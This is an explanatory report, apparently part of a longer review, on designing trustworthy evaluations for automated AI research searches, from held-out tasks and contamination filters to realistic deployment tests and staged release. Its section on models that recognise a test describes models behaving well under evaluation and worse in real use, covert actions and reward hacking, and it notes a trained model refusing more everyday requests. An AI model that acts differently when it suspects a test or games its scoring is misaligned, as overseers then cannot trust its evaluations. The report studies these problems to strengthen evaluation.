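Athanor combined most of the known safeguards in one search. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters, in six areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. The evaluator ran outside the agents' workspaces, so they could not change it. It gave them every score and marked answer on six development tasks. Six other tasks tested the same abilities with different material, and the agents did not know about them.

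The researchers compared the result with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the developer's own assistant version of the model. The agents closed about 99% of the gap between the base model and this version on the development tasks and 97% on the held-out tasks, so almost all of the gain carried over despite detailed feedback. However, some of the held-out tasks were very similar to the development tasks. For example, the logic puzzles in the two sets were halves of the same collection.

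The agents also noticed that good scores were partly due to luck. They re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was only 0.4 points, which helps explain why the search did not go far wrong.

To keep test questions out of the training data, a program outside the agents' control compared every training example with both sets of tasks. It removed an example if at least half of a question's 13-word sequences appeared in it. A 40-word question has 28 such sequences, so 14 matches were enough. The filter removed 40,113 of about 384 million examples. It could not match questions shorter than 13 words and would miss thoroughly reworded ones.

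After the search, Zhou and colleagues scanned everything the agents had read and found no held-out questions. The final model descended from 108 datasets that the agents had built, but the researchers could fully scan only 61 of them. Another 30 were lost with the machines that stored them, and 17 were too large or slow to scan completely. The missing datasets mostly came from material that had already passed the filter, so serious contamination is unlikely.

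Freezing the evaluator also preserved its mistakes. One task allowed only 256 tokens per action. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length used them all before choosing an action and scored zero on that task. It averaged 56.8 on the development tasks, compared with 66.4 for the Instruct version. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement with longer limits, the reasoning version scored 80.5 and the Instruct version 66.5.

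The paper's headline result comes from this second measurement, which the researchers added after the search. The agents' model beat the Instruct version on the held-out tasks by 48.2 to 47.9, but it had lost by 46.7 to 48.0 under the rules set in advance. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the two models are about equally good under both sets of rules. If the differences had been larger, being able to change the rules after the search could have decided which model won.

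### What the safeguards cost

Each safeguard closes some routes and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else holds the test and runs the scoring | Agents reading the answers or changing the scoring code | Failures are harder to diagnose |
| A frozen evaluator | Changes to the scoring during the search | Mistakes in the scoring remain |
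| Filtered training data | Copies of test questions | The filter misses reworded questions |
| Few or coarse scores | Gradual fitting to the test | Agents learn less from each attempt |
| A final test opened once | Choosing a result by its test score | A bug can waste the only attempt |
| Methods registered before scoring | Changing the method or the claim afterwards | A good idea that fails for a minor reason needs a repair and another unused test |
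| A new environment built after the search | Direct influence of the test on the search | New data and labels, and new runs of every baseline |

Coarse feedback may hinder the search only a little, since agents that received one bit per attempt in earlier experiments did as well as those that saw full scores. Limiting the number of attempts hinders it more, since only an extreme cap suppressed reward hacking in Wen and colleagues' study.

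Registration takes little effort and works well with a test that is opened only once. Before scoring, the team records the exact code, the baseline, the measure of success and the rule for handling failed runs.

Scores from a new environment are harder to interpret than scores from a reused one, because a lower score may only mean that the new cases are harder, as with Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images. Running the baseline on the new cases makes the comparison fair but requires extra evaluation runs. Some replacements take little additional work, as when Zhang and colleagues could apply their new inputs to existing kernels without asking the models to write the kernels again.

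### Models that recognise a test

None of these safeguards stops a model from noticing that a situation looks artificial. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They asked each model to classify 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

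The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. They may have been partly detecting writing style. Every model rated sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in judgements of real sessions. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. Because they asked the models directly, the results show what models can recognise, not how often models consider the question unprompted.

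Recognition on this scale could make a test very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. The table assumes that the model scores each case on how real it looks, that the scores for tests and real cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the model's cutoff is halfway between the two means.

| AUROC | Tests recognised | Real cases mistaken for tests | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
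|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 3.9% | 16.1% |

An automated search could make this worse. A method that only made the model better at recognising tests would move it from the first row to the second. The search would keep that method because the model's test results would improve, even though its behaviour in use got worse. Chen and colleagues' test-recognition gate addresses this, but it depends on the model openly showing that it suspects a test.

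It is less clear whether models act on what they recognise, although the example assumes that they always do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about evaluation. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think a simulated action has no consequences.

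*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The paper also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it may not work on a model that developed the problem without being deliberately trained to have it.

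### Secrecy or replacement

No study has directly compared keeping an environment secret with replacing it, but the cases suggest that each matters at a different stage. Secrecy matters more during a search, because agents may request hundreds of scores and nobody can build a new environment for each one. PostTrainBench shows what can happen when agents can access the test. Athanor's agents had extensive feedback from other tasks, but their gains still held up on a hidden set. Athanor is a single search, though, and a longer one might overfit more.

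Replacing the hidden environment matters more over several searches, because people learn from each result even if the agents do not. Publishing a paper about the environment also reveals its existence to future agents, and models can learn about benchmarks from their training data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists explicit recall of known benchmarks as one way models recognise a test. Sometimes the evaluator and the baseline must be replaced too, since new kernel tasks scored by Sakana AI's original code would have had the same flaw.

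A team could check whether a hidden environment needs replacing by scoring the chosen method and a fixed baseline, after each search, in that environment and in a new one built the same way. If the method's advantage over the baseline in the old environment increasingly exceeded its advantage in the new one, the old environment would be influencing the searches. The comparison would not show whether the models recognised both environments as tests, because a new, secret test can look as artificial as an old one.

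## How closely must the environment resemble deployment?

Even an environment kept hidden throughout the search can give misleading results if its conditions differ from those of deployment. No test copies deployment exactly, and most differences are harmless. A difference matters when it changes how well a method works, or which of two methods works better. For example, the day of the week probably doesn't affect how well a help-desk model answers, but the model may do much worse in a conversation that lasts fifty turns.

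### Building a test from real use

A team can begin by listing what varies in deployment and deciding how to include each item.

| What varies | How to include it | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Sample requests from people with different languages and levels of skill | The method helps only fluent English speakers |
| Inputs | Keep the long, damaged and incomplete ones | The code crashes when a field is missing |
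| Tools | Connect the real versions, and sometimes make them return errors | An agent treats an error message as an answer |
| Length of task | Include tasks as long as the longest in regular use | An agent forgets an instruction after several hours |
| Load | Replay both normal and peak traffic | Response times soar when requests queue |
| Hardware | Run the method on every type of machine in service | Code tuned for one chip runs slowly on another |
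| Later training | Apply the next planned training stage, then test again | The improvement wears off |

The simplest way to get test cases is to sample recent usage logs at random. But the logs leave out people who had stopped using the old system, and what people asked of that system may differ from what they will ask of a better one.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a deception test built from de-identified ChatGPT conversations. The researchers picked conversations in which a model often behaved deceptively when it regenerated the last turn. The model being tested writes its own last turn, and another model checks the tested model's reasoning for deception. Because the researchers picked difficult conversations, the test can compare two models but can't measure how often either would deceive ordinary users. An earlier model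 wrote the assistant's previous turns, so the test also can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written them.

Some serious failures are so rare that a sample of logs contains none, and the team has to add them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of overload in a system that distributes work among many coding agents. Replaying normal traffic doesn't test how the system copes with overload, which occurs only when capacity falls or a backlog arrives. The proposed experiment measures normal load and capacity, disables a worker or service for a recorded time, and then releases a controlled backlog of new and repeated requests while the system recovers.

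The environment should also measure drawbacks that the search score and its side-effect gates leave out, such as delays, the time people spend checking results, and the expense of running many copies of a model. One of the weak-to-strong methods required 16 copies.

### What an average hides

Suppose a team is considering a new method for a help-desk model. The model is used under only four conditions, and the method has a different effect in each.

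| Condition | Share of use | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations in English | 70% | +5 |
| Short conversations in other languages | 20% | +3 |
| Long conversations | 8% | −4 |
| Conversations in which a tool fails | 2% | −30 |

If the team tests only the two common conditions, the average gain is

(0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × 3) / 0.90 = 4.6 points.

The average over all use is

0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × 3 − 0.08 × 4 − 0.02 × 30 = 3.2 points.

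The fuller test gives a more accurate average, but the team couldn't tell from either average that the method does great harm when a tool fails. The team might accept that harm if users can simply try again, but no average gain would justify it if the model responds to a failed tool by deleting a customer's records. The team could also keep the old method for tool failures, which would raise the average gain to 3.8 points and remove the worst result.

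The average would also change if the shares did. Each percentage point of use that shifted from short English conversations to tool failures would lower it by 0.35 points. The method would do more harm than good on average once tool failures reached about 11% of use.

A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with a failed tool. Suppose the difference between the two methods on a single conversation has a standard deviation of 50 points. The standard error would be 2.2 points for the overall gain but 16 points for tool failures, so even a 30-point loss on tool failures might be mistaken for chance. If the team instead sampled 125 conversations from each condition, the standard error for tool failures would fall to 4.5 points. The team could still calculate the overall average by weighting each condition by its share of use, but the standard error of that average would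 rise to 3.3 points. A team that cares about both figures can take a random sample and add cases from the rare conditions.

### Why more examples can't replace more environments

In the help-desk example, the four conditions cover all use. Usually a team can test only a few of the many settings in which people will use a method, such as four customers out of thousands. The uncertainty then has two sources. If the true gain varies between settings with a standard deviation of τ, and individual cases vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average gain is

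√( τ²/m + σ²/(mn) ),

where m is the number of environments and n is the number of cases in each. More cases shrink only the second term. With τ = 6 points and m = 4, the first term alone leaves a standard error of 6/√4 = 3 points. The table adds individual variation of σ = 50 points.

| Environments | Cases in each | Total cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 3.9 points |
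| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 3.1 points |
| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 2.9 points |

Testing 400 cases across 16 environments gives a more precise estimate of the average gain than testing 4,000 cases across four. With four environments, the team must also use just four results to estimate how much the gain varies between environments. This widens the 95% confidence interval to about 9.5 points on either side, even with unlimited cases, so an average gain of 5 points would not be clearly different from zero.

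The formula assumes that the environments are a random sample of the settings where the method will run. Public benchmarks rarely are, because people build them where data are easy to get and answers are easy to check. Even a set of sixteen could therefore leave out the same kinds of deployment settings.

### Unseen questions that resemble the old ones

Research on ordinary training shows how little a test on new examples can reveal. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train some copies of language models on a benchmark's training questions and others on its test questions. The copies trained on the test questions scored almost no higher, though they should have had a large advantage. A model with seven billion parameters scored 74.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH either way. On HeadQA, a healthcare benchmark, its score rose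 from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the training questions, and to 75.6% after training on the test questions.

When trained to imitate example answers, the same model scored 23.6% on MATH if the answers were to the training questions and 64.2% if they were to the test questions. Memorising the test answers could therefore raise the score, but reinforcement learning gained little from it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that unseen questions alone are no longer enough to test generalisation. Another possible explanation for the result, and a more encouraging one, is that reinforcement learning taught the models a general skill instead of particular answers. An ordinary test split can't measure how general that skill is, because its questions are too similar to those in training.

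Researchers pooled 44,785 problems and trained models on 2,000 that were similar in meaning. They then tested the models on five sets of 80 other problems, each set further from the training problems than the last.

| Distance from the training problems | Gain with 3 billion parameters | Gain with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
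| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Furthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

A loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems, so it is weak evidence that training did harm. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence. The researchers deliberately chose a narrow training set, and a broader one might have produced gains that carried over further.

In another of their experiments, the average score again hid a difference between models. Models trained on hard mathematics problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Averaged over all five difficulty levels, the two groups' scores were nearly identical.

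### A training effect that faded with distance

The deception test described earlier was part of a larger study of midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training as an assistant. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

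The first tests were multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems. Many of these questions had also served as starting points for the documents. The model that had read about good behaviour did best, and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents.

The pattern mostly disappeared on seven chat tests. The two models trained on extra documents had similar scores on five of them. On a sixth, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour scored higher. Both models matched or beat the one trained without the documents, so training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AI systems in them behaved well. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.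 Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on both kinds of test.

A team that relied on the multiple-choice questions would have adopted a method with no measurable benefit for agents. However, the study covers only one set of documents and one point in training, and its models had no safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect. It therefore can't show that midtraining generally fails to carry over.

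### Gains across more than 50 outside tests

Another OpenAI study had a much better result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. They trained a comparison model on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

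The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations built either by other people or separately by OpenAI. The new model did better on 44 of them (83%), and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

They also looked for overlap between the training and the tests. When the extra conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In another control, a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement, which suggests that the rewards mattered more than the subject.

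Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on data from real use. The new model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The two groups test different behaviours and may have had different room for improvement, so realism may not explain the whole difference. Still, 3.6 points is a better starting estimate of the benefit to users than 9.1.

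The new model also refused more often. Refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which could be a noticeable drawback for a service with many users. The extra refusals don't explain the overall improvement, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when only cases that neither model refused were counted.

To test the effect of later training, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

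The results may differ from those of the midtraining study for several reasons. The midtraining study used mostly fictional documents and then a long stage of unrelated training, whereas the other study rewarded behaviour in realistic conversations. Both studies and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* show how far the effects of training can carry over, but people designed and ran all three, so they can't show whether discoveries made by automated researchers carry over less well than those made by people.

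### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

If a method fails in 1% of cases, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily uses. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent trials, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

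*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small test can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next word fragment, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

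Drawing so many answers is expensive, so they estimate the rate by importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, while keeping it close enough to the original for the two to be comparable. They draw k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ pᵢ / qᵢ.

Here hᵢ is 1 if a judge considers answer i harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model would give that answer with probability pᵢ, and the unsafe version with probability qᵢ. Dividing pᵢ by qᵢ corrects for how much more often the unsafe version gives it.

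Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples will contain none. If an unsafe version of the model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 500 samples from it should contain about 100. If each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original, it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, and the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000.

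In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the sample would probably miss that failure and the estimate would be too low.

Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Researchers had a separate model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. One rewording with much the same meaning raised it to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore may not predict the risk for another wording well.

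Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F(t) is the share of requests whose risk is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher risk is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

If 99.9% of requests are below the threshold, for example, the chance of meeting at least one above it in 1,000 requests is 63%. The predictions were accurate on requests the researchers had set aside. But the researchers split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for estimation and 70% for checking, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both sets. The check shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, whose risk is easier to predict than that of new kinds of request.

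The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on a fallible judge. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. Later work on rare failures includes *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which covers models whose internals are unavailable, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which covers fine-tuned models.

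### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve is an automated search system that has language models propose programs and keeps those that do well on an automatic evaluation. It was used to look for a better way to assign new jobs to machines, and Google has used the resulting rule across its data centres. A poor assignment can use up a machine's memory while leaving processors idle that other jobs then can't use.

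Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and picks the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two favour machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources. If a job needs half of each on one machine, the score is −3. If it needs 20% of the processing capacity and 80% of the memory on another, the score is −5.25, so the job goes to the first machine.

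AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator that used past records of Google's workloads and capacity. The developers then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. After they deployed it across the data centres, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

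Several features of this case made success more likely. The simulator's data came from the same machines that would use the rule, and the held-out workloads were recent. The rule is a short formula, so it is unlikely to overfit to past workloads. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already confirmed can run the job, which limits the harm it could do.

The announcement doesn't give the gain predicted by the simulator, so it isn't clear how closely the predicted and actual gains agreed. It is also a company's account of a success. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives further examples, including a 20% reduction in unnecessary writes by Google's Spanner database, but no search scores to compare with the results in use. Neither announcement includes the number of promising discoveries that failed on the way to production.

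### Held-out workloads and imperfect simulators

Other research on computer systems relies on similar simulators. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes a search for ways to cut cloud computing costs with spot instances, which are cheaper machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. A scheduling policy has to use them as much as possible and still finish each job by its deadline. The search used 30% of the recorded availability data. On the full set, the best policy it found saved 7% more on average than the best published one.

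The full set included the data used in the search, so the 7% gain is only partly a held-out result. If the gain had been 10% on the search data, it would have been about 5.7% on the rest. Reporting the gain on the remaining 70% of the data separately would have given a purely held-out result without any new simulation.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later reran the task with searches of 100 steps instead of 400, repeating each three times. On its measure of cost, where lower is better, the published human policy scored 101.7. OpenEvolve, the search tool behind the original result, averaged 112.7 with one language model and 107.4 with another. A different tool, GEPA, averaged 99.1 and 95.7. Because the new searches were shorter, they don't contradict the original result, but they show that such a search can easily end with a policy worse than the human one.

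Cheng and colleagues use simulators because real systems are often far slower to test and have too much code for a language model to read at once. They stress that the results can only be as good as the evaluator, and recommend varied test workloads. Some of their simulators are very simple. The one used to find a fivefold speed-up in balancing work between graphics processors had 168 lines of code and modelled demand from two public datasets.

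A simple simulator can be good enough for choosing between designs if its errors don't change which one is faster. Suppose it predicts that design A will take 100 milliseconds and design B 110, but it leaves out a 20-millisecond delay. If the delay affects both designs equally, A is still faster. If it affects only A, the true times are 120 and 110, and B is the better choice. Whether the error matters also depends on the workload. If only one request in five triggers A's delay, A averages 104 milliseconds and is faster than B.

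In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when a faulty simulator still identifies the best design. They introduced errors into a simulator of a system that serves language models, then created 29 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair had different workloads, but the faulty simulator ranked the same design best for both. The original simulator ranked that design best for only one of them. A model that always trusted the faulty simulator would therefore be right half the time.

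When they could study the faulty simulator's code and results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did nearly as well as with the original simulator. Most of the 13 models did much worse, even when they identified the error. GPT-6 Sol was correct about 95% of the time when the recommendation was good but only 37% of the time when it was bad. For Grok 4.7, the figures were about 77% and 57%. Asking the models to review their answers helped some and led others to make new mistakes.

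The researchers treated the original simulator as correct, although it also simplifies real systems. Their results still suggest that a team shouldn't let an agent decide whether a simulator is good enough. Running the best few designs on the real system would be a direct check. This check matters even more when the simulator changes during the search, as in *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026), where language models improve the simulator alongside the designs it evaluates.

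### Code that passes its tests

In software, the scoring rule can be less realistic than the task. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of those solutions was ready to merge. Common problems included missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting.

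In 2026, METR asked the maintainers of several projects to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and they used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rejection rate for current agents may be lower.

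New problems with the same kind of automatic test would not have revealed these faults, because that kind of test does not check for them. A maintainer's review is much closer to the actual decision about whether to use the code. But reviews are slow and reviewers disagree, so they suit a final sample better than every step of a search. InfoQ (2026) quotes JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, describing a similar division of labour, in which AlphaEvolve narrows the search while engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

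### The case for and against close copies

The argument for realism is that nobody knows in advance which details matter. A copy of deployment includes details that designers would not have thought to add, such as the odd mixture of jobs in a data centre. It is also harder for a model to recognise as a test. The smaller gains on OpenAI's production-based evaluations suggest that artificial tests can overstate a benefit even when they correctly show its direction.

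Close copies of the deployment environment are expensive to build and run. They often contain private data, which prevents outsiders from checking the results. They also go out of date as users, tools and prices change, and a new method may change how people behave, so even an exact copy of past use would miss problems that arise later.

Artificial environments let a team create conditions that have not occurred yet and change one thing at a time. They can also provide unlimited new cases. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), for example, uses a packing problem in which items of random sizes arrive one at a time. Agents know that each bin holds 150 and that the sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, so they can generate as many practice sequences as they like. The 100 sequences in the final evaluation stay hidden.

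Hidden random sequences are a fair test of whether a packing rule works for sequences of the same kind. A warehouse might instead receive many identical boxes in the morning and large ones in the afternoon, and a rule that handles this pattern badly could still score well on the hidden sequences. Adding more artificial settings would help only if one of them included such a pattern.

How much realism a team needs depends on the decision it is making. An artificial environment may be enough to choose between two methods. To predict savings, the team also needs each condition to appear about as often as it does in deployment. To judge whether a method is safe, it needs rare and hostile cases, which a copy of recent use may lack. A team could run a few methods in both an artificial and a realistic environment. If the methods ranked the same in both, it could use the artificial one for most tests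 and return to the realistic one whenever deployment changed.

### Release in stages

The last test is deployment itself. In a staged release, a team gives the new method to a small share of users or machines, chosen at random, and keeps the old method for the rest. It compares the two groups, increases the share if the results are good, and restores the old method if they are not. As with any final test, the team should choose the measurements and stopping conditions before the release starts.

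Comparing groups with and without a change over the same period protects against mistaking outside events for its effect. A scheduling rule may seem to save 1% in the week after its introduction only because demand fell, but a fall in demand would affect both groups.

A small release can still miss rare failures. Suppose a service has a million uses a day and gives a new method 1% of them for a week, or 70,000 uses. If the method causes a serious failure once in 100,000 uses, the trial has about a 50% chance of seeing none. At full scale, the method would cause about ten a day. The team also has to notice the failures, and users may not realise that an answer was wrong.

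Other problems depend on the scale of the release. A method that calls a shared database more often may work well for 1% of users but overload the database when everyone has it. Attackers may ignore a method until it is widespread. Harm can also appear after the trial ends, as when code that works today makes next year's changes harder.

A staged release exposes real people to the risk, so it suits failures that are small and reversible. A team can replace a slower scheduling rule within hours, but it can't undo the release of private data or recall a model whose weights it has published. For irreversible failures like these, the evidence has to come before the release, from environments that include the dangerous conditions without the real consequences.
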